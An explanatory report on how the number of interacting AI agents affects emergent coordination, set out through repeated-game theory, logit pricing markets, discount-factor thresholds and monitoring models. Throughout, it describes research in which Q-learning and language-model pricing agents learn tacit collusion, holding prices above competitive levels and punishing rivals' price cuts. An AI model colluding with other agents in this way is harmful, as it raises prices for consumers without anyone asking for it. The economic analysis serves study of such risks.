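# How the number of interacting AI agents affects emergent coordination

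## What do coordination and collusion mean, and how are they measured?

Emergent coordination is joint behaviour that agents arrive at through repeated interaction, without having been programmed for it or having agreed to it. One form well known to economists is tacit collusion, in which sellers hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message between them. This has become a practical concern because firms increasingly leave pricing to software, and lately to language models. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative-AI pricing tools.

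Economic theory has predicted since the 1960s that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows, and laboratory experiments with people support this. It is less settled whether the same is true of software that learns. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, points out that research on pricing algorithms, with few exceptions, covers markets with only two sellers. Comparing markets of different sizes also takes some care, because the competitive and collusive benchmarks change when a seller joins.

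### Repeated games, dilemmas and conventions

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice every round, and each can base its next move on what the others did before. Players care about their payoffs in all rounds but give less weight to later ones. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. At δ = 0.95, a dollar next round is worth 95 cents now, and a dollar ten rounds away is worth about 60 cents.

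A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own. It can be a bad result for everyone. *Lectures 5–6* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a graduate course at MIT, gives the example of two partners who each choose to work or shirk. If both work, each gets 2. If both shirk, each gets 0. If only one shirks, the shirker gets 3 and the worker loses 1. Shirking earns a player 1 more whatever the partner does, so in a single round the only equilibrium is for both to shirk, even though both would be better off if both worked. A situation like this, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma.

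Repeating the game gives players a reason to cooperate, because a player who shirks today can expect the other to shirk tomorrow. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation as an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the patience required depends on the number of players. Shirking forever is also an equilibrium, and theory alone does not determine which of the two a group of learners will reach.

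Other situations involve no temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes two people who want to have dinner together and can choose between two restaurants. Each gets 1 if they pick the same restaurant, whichever it is, and 0 otherwise. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, because once they have settled on one, neither has a reason to go to the other. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis used such cases to define a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem that lasts because everyone conforms and expects the others to. Driving on the right is an example. Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. It is hard to say what that would mean for software, so this report uses a simpler definition: a convention is a choice that everyone follows because others do, and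 that nobody gains by abandoning.

Some philosophers use the word more broadly. Robert Sugden, for instance, would also count a habit of returning favours in a repeated social dilemma. The narrow sense is more useful for studying the effect of the number of agents, because each newcomer to a social dilemma has a reason to defect, while a newcomer to an established convention has good reason to follow it. The hard part of a convention is getting everyone to make the same choice initially.

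### When high prices count as collusion, and when collusion is emergent

Pricing is a social dilemma, but researchers disagree about how strongly high prices indicate collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) defines collusion as requiring a scheme of reward and punishment, in which a price cut today brings low prices from rivals tomorrow. Without such a scheme, sellers may be charging high prices because they have not learned that cutting them would be more profitable. An older simulation by the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak gives some support to this concern, because its algorithms held back output even more when they had no memory, and so could not punish rivals, than when they had memory.

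*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" more loosely, for any prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also define it by outcomes, but require that they arise "without human design". The looser usage is convenient because every experiment measures prices or profits, but not all of them test for punishment. However, it makes results harder to interpret when the number of sellers changes, because lower profits in a larger market might come from weaker threats or just from a difference in how well the agents have learned.

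Coordination is "emergent" when it is neither programmed nor agreed. The algorithms of Calvano and colleagues fit this definition because they were not instructed to collude, exchanged no messages and started with no knowledge of the market. The definition applies less clearly to language models. Fish and colleagues told theirs to maximise long-run profit without mentioning retaliation or price wars, but the models had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing, and nobody yet knows what in that training makes them tend to avoid price wars. For these agents, "emergent" can only mean that no one asked for the behaviour. Having many agents does not make coordination emergent either. About 10,000 agents worked together on the proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026), but their coordination was not emergent because the team was built to serve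 one goal.

### What "the number of agents" can mean

The "number of interacting AI agents" can refer to at least three quantities. One is the number of rivals in a single market. The same sellers interact every period, as in a small cartel, and each seller's profit depends on every other seller's price. Adding a seller divides the customers among more sellers and gives the others one more price to track.

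Another is the number of users of a shared resource, such as a fishery or a congested road. The larger the group, the less any one user's restraint helps. Wolitzky (2024) observes in *Lecture 8* of the same course that arrangements for managing resources often cover larger groups, whose members may come and go and may see only part of what the others do.

The number of agents can also mean the size of the population from which partners are drawn. In the standard version, N players split into random pairs each period, and each player sees only what its own partner did. Each game has two players regardless of N, but the chance of meeting the same partner in the next period is 1/(N − 1), which is one in nine for ten agents and one in 999 for a thousand. As N grows, threatening to punish a particular partner therefore quickly becomes less effective.

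A hundred agents who meet in pairs are still playing a two-player game, while a hundred sellers in one market are playing a hundred-player game. Applying a finding about one to the other requires further argument.

### How the two kinds of agent choose

A Q-learning agent works by trial and error. It keeps a table with a cell for every combination of situation and action, and each cell holds its current estimate of the long-run value of taking that action in that situation. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period and the action is one of 15 possible prices, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 cells. After each period the agent updates the one cell it has just used:

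$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,[\,\text{profit} + \delta \times \text{best } Q \text{ in the next situation}\,]$$

Here α, the learning rate, sets how fast new experience replaces old. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to discover its value. It explores like this constantly at first, then less often over time. Learning is slow because only one cell changes per period. With mid-range settings, two sellers took 850,000 periods on average to settle into stable behavior. The table also grows steeply with the number of rivals, since the situation includes every seller's last price. With four sellers and the same 15 prices, each agent has 759,375 cells to fill, so adding sellers makes learning harder as well as changing incentives. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, which can apply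 what it has learned to similar situations.

A language-model agent has no such table and starts instead with what it learned in training, first from predicting the next piece of text in a large body of writing and then from further training to give answers that people find satisfactory. In each period, Fish and colleagues sent the model a new prompt with its goal, its cost, a price ceiling, up to 100 periods of market history, and the plans and insights it had written down the period before. The model then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price. It can carry what it learns from one period to the next only through this text. Lee's prompts were shorter, with 20 periods of history and two notes of at most 40 words each. The model picks its words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature (1 for all of Lee's agents), so the same prompt can produce different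 prices. Neither main design imposed a discount factor. The prompts asked for profit "in the long run" or "over the long run", and how much weight a model then gives to the future is unknown.

### The logit market

Most pricing simulations use the same market, and *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes it as the field's standard benchmark. Each of n sellers offers one product, and customers may also buy nothing. Seller i's share of the customers is

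$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{(a-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

where p is price, a is quality and a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, the "outside option". The differentiation parameter μ measures how far customers see the products as different. When it is close to zero, nearly everyone buys the cheapest. The usual values are quality 2, cost 1, differentiation 0.25 and outside option 0. A seller's profit is its price minus its cost, times its share.

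Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the joint-monopoly price maximises the sellers' total profit. With identical sellers and cost c, they solve

$$p_{\text{competitive}} = c + \frac{\mu}{1-q}, \qquad p_{\text{monopoly}} = c + \frac{\mu}{1-nq}$$

where q is each seller's share at the price in question. Both depend on the number of sellers, and they move in opposite directions. As sellers join, each one's share q shrinks, and the competitive price falls towards 1.25. The joint-monopoly price is held down only by customers who walk away, whose share is 1 − nq. More products on offer mean that fewer of them walk away at any given price, so a monopolist who owned all the products would charge more. If nobody could walk away, the joint-monopoly price would have no upper limit.

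| Sellers | Competitive price | Joint-monopoly price | Profit per seller, competitive | Profit per seller, joint monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 2.23 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

In Lee's four-seller market, each seller can earn more by defecting from the joint-monopoly price. If one cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three keep theirs, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and each rival's falls to 0.08.

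Raw prices therefore cannot be used to compare collusion between markets with different numbers of sellers. A price of 1.47 is the competitive price with two sellers, but with four it is about a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the joint-monopoly price. A price of 1.93 is the joint-monopoly price with two sellers but is below the joint-monopoly price with four. If average prices were 1.47 in both markets, a researcher might conclude that the number of sellers made no difference, even though the four-seller market was more collusive.

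### Profit gain

The usual remedy is to rescale profits. Calvano and colleagues define the profit gain as

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

where π̄ is the average profit per seller, πᴺ the profit at the competitive price and πᴹ the profit at the joint-monopoly price, both worked out for the number of sellers actually in the market. Δ is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the joint-monopoly level.

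Profit gain (Δ) does not rise in proportion to price. Profits barely change near the joint-monopoly price, so four sellers who all charge 1.93 already have a Δ of about 0.95, although they have covered only 83 percent of the distance between the two prices. A low Δ can result from excessively high prices as well as from fierce competition. If all four sellers charge more than about 2.7, they lose so many customers that Δ turns negative, as it would in a price war. Lee therefore reports a price index alongside Δ.

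Small differences in Δ can also be misleading when agents can choose only from a list of prices. In the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, the competitive price is not on the list, and sellers who settle on the nearest price above it already have a Δ of about 0.12. A Δ of 1 is a sensible upper limit only if the sellers are patient enough for full collusion to be an equilibrium, which must be rechecked whenever a seller is added.

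## Why should more players make cooperation harder to sustain?

Cooperation in a repeated social dilemma depends on how the immediate gain from defecting compares with the later profit lost by defecting. Adding players usually makes the gain larger relative to the loss, so players have to be more patient for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Each player also has to trust more players at once. For software agents as patient as those in the best-known simulations, this need for trust seems to be the more serious obstacle in small markets. This section assumes that everyone sees every past action.

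### What the folk theorem guarantees

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave the version of the folk theorem that most work on collusion still uses. It shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than a Nash equilibrium of a single round. Players stick to the outcome as long as everyone else has, and after any deviation they play the single-round equilibrium forever, so nobody gains by deviating. The threat is credible because once the others have gone back to competing, each player's best response is to compete as well.

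Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that harsher punishments can sustain more outcomes. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player. Any feasible outcome that gives everyone more than their minimax payoff can be an equilibrium if players are patient enough. But holding someone to the minimax payoff can hurt the punishers too, so they need a reason to carry out the punishment. Two players can minimax each other for a set number of periods. With three or more, there may be no set of actions that minimaxes everyone at once, and the punishers need a reward afterwards. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore add a condition called full dimensionality, roughly that players' payoffs do not all have to move together. Ordinary pricing markets satisfy it. Adding players beyond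 the third requires no further condition, although larger groups may need more patience.

The theorem also requires a game without a known last round. In a social dilemma like the one between the two partners, nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so everyone defects in it. Because everyone will defect in that round anyway, it can't serve as punishment for defecting in the round before, so everyone defects then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Lee avoided this problem by telling the language models that the game would last an unknown number of rounds.

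### How patient sellers have to be

Suppose that n identical sellers each earn a cooperative profit πᶜ per period, and that any deviation makes everyone compete forever, which gives each of them the competitive profit πᴺ. Economists call this plan a grim trigger. A seller that deviates in the most profitable way earns πᴰ once and πᴺ in every later period. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\frac{\pi^{C}}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; \pi^{D} + \frac{\delta\,\pi^{N}}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^{D}-\pi^{C}}{\pi^{D}-\pi^{N}}$$

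The fraction on the right is the critical discount factor. It rises with the gain from defecting and falls as competition becomes more painful.

The simplest case is price competition between sellers of identical goods, where all customers buy from the cheapest. Competition drives the price down to cost, so πᴺ is zero. If the sellers collude, each gets 1/n of the monopoly profit, but a seller that undercuts the others by a cent gets almost all of it. The condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. This condition is the same for every collusive price up to the monopoly price, so the sellers cannot make collusion easier by agreeing on a lower price.

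In quantity competition, sellers choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Let the price be A − Q, where Q is total output, and let production cost nothing. The three profits are then

$$\pi^{N}=\frac{A^2}{(n+1)^2}, \qquad \pi^{C}=\frac{A^2}{4n}, \qquad \pi^{D}=\frac{A^2(n+1)^2}{16n^2}$$

The cooperative profit comes from splitting the monopoly output A/2 equally. The deviation profit comes from the best response to rivals who each keep to their share. Putting the three into the general formula gives

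$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{(n+1)^2}{(n+1)^2+4n}$$

The logit market has no such simple formula, but the calculation is easy numerically. The results below use the usual parameter values and treat the joint-monopoly price as the cooperative price.

| Sellers | Identical goods, price competition | Linear quantity competition | Logit market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
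| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The critical discount factor rises with n in all three markets, but more slowly where a defector cannot take every customer. In the logit market with four sellers, a defector does best by cutting its price from 2.05 to about 1.61, which raises its share of customers from 19 to 59 percent. The rest stay with a rival or buy nothing. Competition also gets harsher as sellers join, so the amount each seller stands to lose per period barely changes between two and five sellers (0.115 and 0.108), while the one-off gain from defecting more than doubles, from 0.074 to 0.174.

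Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95 in their main experiment, and many later simulations have done the same. At that value, a loss repeated in every future period weighs 19 times as much as the same loss suffered once today. With five sellers, a defector gains 0.174 once and loses future profits worth 2.05, about twelve times as much. Punishment can also be temporary, since two periods at the competitive price are enough to deter a defector in markets of three to five sellers, and four are enough with ten. The algorithms of Calvano and colleagues punished price cuts in this way, returning to high prices after a while. So if prices in a simulated logit market collapse when the fifth seller joins, impatience is not the reason.

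Sellers' patience eventually limits how many of them can sustain cooperation. At δ = 0.95, a grim trigger can sustain the joint-monopoly outcome with up to 20 sellers of identical goods, 73 sellers in the quantity market and about 90 in the logit market. More sellers could still cooperate in the logit market by charging slightly less. If 100 of them charged 2.50 instead of the joint-monopoly price of 2.71, the critical discount factor would fall to 0.93, and they would still have a profit gain (Δ) of about 0.95.

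A discount factor of 0.95 may also be too low for software that changes prices often. An interest rate of 5 percent a year corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.95 if sellers set prices once a year, but about 0.9999 if they set them daily. If a rival notices a price cut within a day, the defector has very little time to profit from it.

### When splitting a market helps collusion

More sellers do not always raise the critical discount factor. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) point out that it falls as sellers are added in some standard market models, and conclude that theory gives no general rule. The best-known argument that more sellers can make collusion easier comes from Kühn (2012), who considers firms whose capacity is small relative to total demand in *How Market Fragmentation Can Facilitate Collusion*. Dividing the industry's capacity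 among more of these firms makes collusion easier and raises the highest price they can sustain. Collusion remains possible no matter how many firms share the capacity.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Customers want 100 units and will pay up to $1 for each, production costs nothing, and the industry can make 150 units in total. Suppose first that two firms can make 75 units each. If they collude, each sells 50 units and earns $50. A defector can sell only 75 units, for just under $75. If they compete, each still earns $25 on average in equilibrium, because it can always charge $1 for the 25 units that its rival cannot supply. The critical discount factor is (75 − 50)/(75 − 25), or 0.5.

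If the same capacity is divided among three firms with 50 units each, any two of them can serve the whole market, so competition drives profits to zero. Colluding firms earn $33 each and a defector earns $50, which gives a critical discount factor of one third. The factor stays at one third if ten or a hundred firms split the same capacity, because a defector can still sell only 1.5 times its collusive share. Without capacity limits, a defector among a hundred firms could sell a hundred times its share.

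Kühn's argument depends on the defector running out of goods, which never happens in the standard logit market. There, one defector among 100 sellers would go from under 1 percent of customers to about 51 percent, a sixtyfold increase that few shops or hotels could handle. The table above therefore probably overstates how much patience a large market of such sellers requires. The argument does not apply to a seller of downloads, which can serve any number of customers. It also keeps total capacity fixed, whereas most simulations give each added seller a new product and as much capacity as it needs.

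Kühn's real-world example is the English electricity industry, where generation capacity became much more fragmented. In the 2012 article, Kühn wrote that this did not reduce the margin between price and cost. In the earlier discussion paper, also called *How Market Fragmentation Can Facilitate Collusion*, Kühn wrote that margins had increased. Both statements rest on a study by the economist Andrew Sweeting. Either result would be surprising if more firms always meant more competition, but a single industry cannot show that capacity limits were the reason.

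Collusion also depends on the relative size of firms. In *The Coordinated Effects of Mergers in Differentiated Products Markets*, Kühn (2004) models firms that own different numbers of products. When all firms set the same price, even during punishments, the smallest and largest firms determine the highest price that collusion can sustain. The smallest is the most tempted to undercut a high price because it has the most customers to win from others, while the largest is the least willing to join a price war because it has the most to lose. If the largest firm buys another and the smallest is unchanged, the highest sustainable price therefore falls, even though there are fewer firms. The result changes when firms can set different prices. In Kühn's calculations for two firms, the one that grew then usually charged more and the one that shrank charged less. A simulation that only adds identical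 sellers misses these effects, so its results may not apply to a market with one dominant seller and many small ones.

### Doubt about the other players

If the critical discount factor is low enough, nobody gains by leaving a cooperative arrangement once it exists. Starting one is riskier, because a seller that raises its price first loses customers if the others do not follow. This doubt about whether others will cooperate is called strategic uncertainty, and it is the leading candidate explanation for why cooperation fails among players patient enough to sustain it.

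Suppose that cooperating pays only if all n − 1 others also cooperate, and that a player needs this to happen with probability at least q. If the others decide independently, the player must expect each of them to cooperate with probability

$$p = q^{1/(n-1)}$$

For q = 0.5, this threshold is 0.50 in a group of 2, 0.84 in a group of 5, 0.93 in a group of 10 and 0.993 in a group of 100. A player that thinks each of the others is 80 percent likely to cooperate would therefore join a group of 2 but not a group of 5.

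Martínez-Martínez and Normann separate this effect from patience with a dilemma in which the critical discount factor is the same for every group size. A player's payoff depends on the fraction of the others who cooperate. Everyone gets 1 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect. A lone defector gets 1 + g, and a lone cooperator loses l. The critical discount factor is g/(1 + g).

They then suppose that each of the others either follows a grim trigger or always defects. A player who thinks these equally likely prefers the grim trigger if

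$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{g+l}{g+l+(1/2)^{\,n-2}}$$

With g = l = 1, cooperation is an equilibrium at any group size once δ reaches 0.5. But a player with these fifty-fifty beliefs cooperates only if δ is at least 0.67 in a group of two, 0.94 in a group of five and 0.97 in a group of six. At δ = 0.95, this player would cooperate in a group of five but not in a group of six.

The same reasoning works for the logit market. Let each rival either start at the joint-monopoly price and follow a grim trigger, or charge the competitive price forever, and compare the same two plans for the seller itself. At δ = 0.95, the seller needs to put the following probability on each rival cooperating:

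| Sellers | Probability needed for each rival |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.72 |

These figures are lower than those for q = 0.5 because a patient seller will accept a small chance of success when success brings years of high profits. But they rise much faster than the critical discount factor. With two sellers, a seller will cooperate even if it thinks its rival is very unlikely to, but with five it must think each rival is nearly as likely to cooperate as not. Strategic uncertainty could therefore stop cooperation at around five sellers, though the calculation does not show that it must, since a seller who gives each rival a 50% chance of cooperating would still cooperate. The calculation also leaves out less risky ways to begin, such as raising the price a little and seeing who follows.

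The effect of adding players depends on the assumption that they decide independently. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) also considers the opposite extreme, in which the other players either all cooperate or all defect. Adding players then makes no difference to the trust required, because trusting one is the same as trusting them all. Experiments with people support the independent version, at least for cooperation that lasts beyond the first rounds, but it may be less suitable for software. If five sellers run the same language model with the same prompt, their choices are likely to be correlated, and the number effect could then be weaker than it is among people. Five sellers using different vendors' models would be closer to the independent case.

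A Q-learning agent has no beliefs about its rivals, only estimates of what each action has earned, so the number of rivals affects it through experience. If each rival independently charges a high price in half of all periods, four rivals all do so at once in only 6 percent of periods, and nine rivals in 0.2 percent. An agent with many rivals therefore gets few chances to learn that high prices are profitable when everyone charges them.

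### Which equilibrium learners reach

The folk theorem allows joint-monopoly prices, permanent competition and almost any outcome in between. It does not establish whether agents that learn by trial and error will reach any equilibrium. Two theoretical papers have tried to connect the theorem to learning.

Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, studied Q-learners that remember a limited number of past periods. For practically every payoff that the folk theorem allows, they found an equilibrium that Q-learners can maintain while continuing to learn, provided the players are patient and remember enough. This holds for any finite number of players. However, the agents' tables must start close to those of the equilibrium, so they must already favor high prices and include a suitable response to a price cut. The algorithms of Calvano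 and colleagues started without either. Learning therefore need not destroy collusion in a large group, but the result does not explain how the group would reach it.

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) identifies which equilibria a particular kind of learner reaches. Each firm has a belief about how its rivals respond to recent history. It plays a near-best response to that belief for a long time, then tests the belief against what it has observed. If the belief fails, the firm draws a new one at random. If it passes, the firm usually keeps it but occasionally replaces it at random anyway, and does so less often the more profit it expects. The firm with the lowest profit is therefore the most likely to disrupt the current arrangement. As these occasional replacements become very rare, the firms spend almost all their time in the equilibria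 that give the worst-off firm the highest profit.

Wang and Wu apply this to quantity competition with any number of firms. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe one another accurately enough, every long-run outcome gives even the worst-off firm more than it would earn under competition. When the firms are identical, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. This contradicts the idea that collusion must eventually fail as the number of firms grows. However, these firms can work out a best response because they know their own costs and the market, which the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues could not do.

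The theorem also describes only the very long run, and the number of firms strongly affects how long that might be. A firm needs a belief about what each rival will do after every history it can remember. With five possible output levels and a memory of one period, there are at least 25 histories for two firms, 3,125 for five and almost 10 million for ten. Firms that draw new beliefs at random from so many possibilities could take far longer to reach collusion than any real market lasts.

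## What changes when players cannot see who cheated?

When players cannot observe one another perfectly, they may miss a defection or mistake bad luck for cheating. Both problems tend to get worse as a group grows. How much worse depends on whether players can tell from the available information who defected, and on whether they can punish one member without punishing everyone.

### Secret price cuts

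*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats collusion as a problem of information. A seller who has agreed to a high price can profit by secretly offering a discount. The other sellers rarely see the discount, but they do see customers leaving, which also happens by chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares them to someone playing dice with a possible cheat. Losing 20 of 50 rounds when the expected number is 15 might be bad luck, but if such losses continue long enough, the player will conclude that the die is unfair.

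Stigler calculated how many customers a price-cutter could gain before rivals became suspicious. Suppose a market has 100 regular buyers, each with a 90 percent chance of returning to their usual seller. With two sellers, a price-cutter can add about 4 percent to its normal sales without arousing suspicion. With ten sellers, it can add about 5 percent from each rival, or about 50 percent in total. The undetected gain from each rival hardly changes, so the total incentive to cut prices grows roughly in proportion to the number of rivals. If the nine rivals pool what they know, they can reduce the gain to about 29 percent, but one of them may also be cutting prices.

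New customers are harder to monitor because no seller has lost them. If one new buyer appears for every ten old ones, a price-cutter can add 5.8 percent to its sales in a market with two sellers, 17.2 percent with ten and 25.1 percent with twenty, even if its rivals pool their information.

A secret discount is also more likely to leak when more buyers receive it. If each buyer has a 1 percent chance of revealing it to a rival seller, a discount to 100 buyers leaks with probability 63 percent, and a discount to 1,000 buyers is almost certain to leak. Stigler therefore expected collusion to work better against small buyers than against large ones. By the same reasoning, a software agent that negotiates privately with a few large buyers has much more scope for secret cuts than an online shop that shows everyone the same price.

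Stigler's own data only modestly supported the theory. Among AM radio stations in four American states, advertising rates were about 5 percent lower in counties with twice as many stations, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how sellers can collude even when they cannot see who cheated. In their model, each firm chooses how much to produce and sees only the market price, which depends on total output and random changes in demand. The firms restrict output as long as the price stays above an agreed trigger. If it falls below the trigger, they all produce the competitive quantity for a fixed time, giving up their collusive profits, and then return to collusion.

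In this equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war results from weak demand. The firms know this, but they must still carry out the punishment, because if they forgave low prices, each would start to overproduce and blame demand. The price does not reveal which firm produced too much, and the firms could not punish that firm separately even if it did.

Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices, a 2.5 percent chance of triggering a price war in any collusive week, and wars of ten weeks. Price wars then occur about once a year and take up a fifth of the time. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. Repeated price wars can therefore be part of a stable collusive arrangement, although an observer might take them as evidence that collusion keeps failing.

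### One public signal for a whole group

The philosopher David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow but that a thousand people could not. Each neighbour knows the project will end if they don't do their part, whereas each of a thousand people will try to leave the work to others. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) examine when Hume's claim holds. Much of the earlier theory held the number of players fixed and made them very patient, but Sugaya and Wolitzky let patience, group size and the quality of information vary together.

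In one social dilemma, a player's payoff is the fraction of the group that cooperates, minus a fixed amount if the player cooperates. If that amount is 0.5, each player gets 0.5 when everyone cooperates and 0 when everyone defects. A lone defector in a large group gets almost 1. After each period, a public signal shows only whether anyone defected.

If nobody makes mistakes, this single bit of information can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. A defection always changes the signal and sets off a grim trigger, so a discount factor of 0.5 is enough for ten players or a million.

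Suppose each player who means to cooperate accidentally defects 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. In a group of 500, the chance that a player's 499 partners all cooperate as intended is 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.7 percent. In the other 99.3 percent of periods, the signal shows a defection whatever that player does, so the player can defect with almost no effect on what the group learns.

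The group could use a more forgiving signal, such as whether more than ten players defected. A player's choice then changes the signal only if exactly ten others defect, and in a very large group any particular number of defections is unlikely. No signal with a fixed number of possible values can avoid this problem as the group grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that, for a given discount factor, the number of bits needed to support cooperation is proportional to the number of players.

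### How much information a group needs

Their measure of information is channel capacity, a concept from the theory of communication. Let X be the list of what every player actually did, mistakes included, and let Y be the public signal. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from seeing Y. Channel capacity is the largest value this can take, whatever the players intend to do:

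$$C = \max I(X;Y)$$

With natural logarithms, a yes-or-no answer has a capacity of at most log 2, or about 0.69. A public record of whether each of N players cooperated has a capacity of 0.69 × N. A market price affected by random demand carries information only about total output, so its capacity stays below a fixed limit however many firms there are.

Because players' mistakes are independent, the information that the signal provides about each of them adds up to no more than C. The average player therefore accounts for at most C/N. If that amount is tiny, the player's choices barely affect the signal, and the group can't make the player's future depend much on them. Patience makes future rewards count for more, but a longer record also accumulates more random error. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, had already worked out how patience and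 accurate monitoring jointly limit incentives. Applying that bound to large groups, they show that cooperation is impossible when

$$\frac{(1-\delta)N}{C}$$

is large enough. "Impossible" means that in every equilibrium the average player behaves almost as if there were no future. A few players may still resist temptation. In a market with one seller and many buyers, for instance, only the seller may be tempted to cheat by lowering quality. A single public signal about that seller can be enough, no matter how many buyers there are.

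Cooperation becomes possible when (1 − δ)N log N / C is small, provided the group uses its information well. One way to do this is random auditing, which makes each player's action public with the same probability in each period. The group then adjusts each player's future payoff based on that player's own record. The result assumes that the one-off gain from defecting stays bounded as the group grows, so it does not cover sellers of identical goods in a market that grows with the number of sellers, where a defector could win more and more customers.

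For 1,000 players with δ = 0.95, (1 − δ)N is 50. If the public signal is a single bit, dividing by 0.69 gives about 72, which suggests that cooperation will fail. If the signal records what each player did, dividing by 693 gives 0.07. Multiplying by log N raises this to 0.5, which is much more favourable to cooperation but not clearly small enough to guarantee it.

These figures show only orders of magnitude, because the theorems describe what happens as the ratios become extremely large or small. The exact upper limit on the average player's gain from deviating is

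$$\bar u\,\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-2\tau)}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{C}{N}}$$

where τ is the error rate and ū is the difference between a player's best and worst payoffs. With 1,000 players, a one-bit signal and 1 percent errors, this limit is about 16 times ū. Since no player could ever gain more than ū, the theorem rules out nothing in that case. The limit falls below ū only in groups of more than about 250,000, or about 1,700 if the error rate is 10 percent.

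Following Green (1980) and Sabourian (1990), several economists had already proved that if patience stays fixed and each player has only a small effect on what others observe, behaviour becomes nearly short-sighted as the population grows. Cooperation therefore fails in very large populations. Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998) and al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (2000, 2001) measured information by the number of values the public signal can take. Those results did not show how much more patience or information would make up for a larger group. Adapting their arguments gives a condition with (1 − δ)² in place of 1 − δ. At δ = 0.95 this term is 20 times smaller, which makes the condition much less restrictive.

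### Punishing everyone or only the offender

A price war is a collective punishment, since it hurts the innocent along with the guilty. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that in a noisy group, such punishment works only if patience grows exponentially with the number of players. Better monitoring does not solve the problem, because a collective punishment falls on everyone even when players know exactly who defected.

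The best collective scheme punishes everybody if the number of players who defect in one period exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is low, ordinary mistakes soon end cooperation. If it is high, one player's defection almost never determines whether the threshold is crossed, so the punishment must be enormous to deter anyone.

The game with a cost of 0.5 and 1 percent errors shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose that everyone starts defecting forever as soon as the number of defections in a period exceeds the threshold, and choose the best threshold for each group size. The discount factor must then be at least as high as follows:

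| Players | Chance that all the others act correctly | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.9998 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | about 20 nines after the decimal point |

With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, collective punishment can therefore support full cooperation among 100 players but not among 500. Sellers who set prices daily have a discount factor of 0.9999, which is only just enough for 1,000 players. No realistic discount factor is high enough for 10,000.

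Targeted punishment avoids this because each player's future depends on that player's own record. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel of more than 7,000 producers who make over 90 percent of Canada's maple syrup. The federation monitors its members' sales and can have a rule-breaker's sugar shack searched and syrup impounded. The producer may also face fines and legal action, and can eventually lose the farm. Fear of starting a price war does not seem to restrain individual producers.

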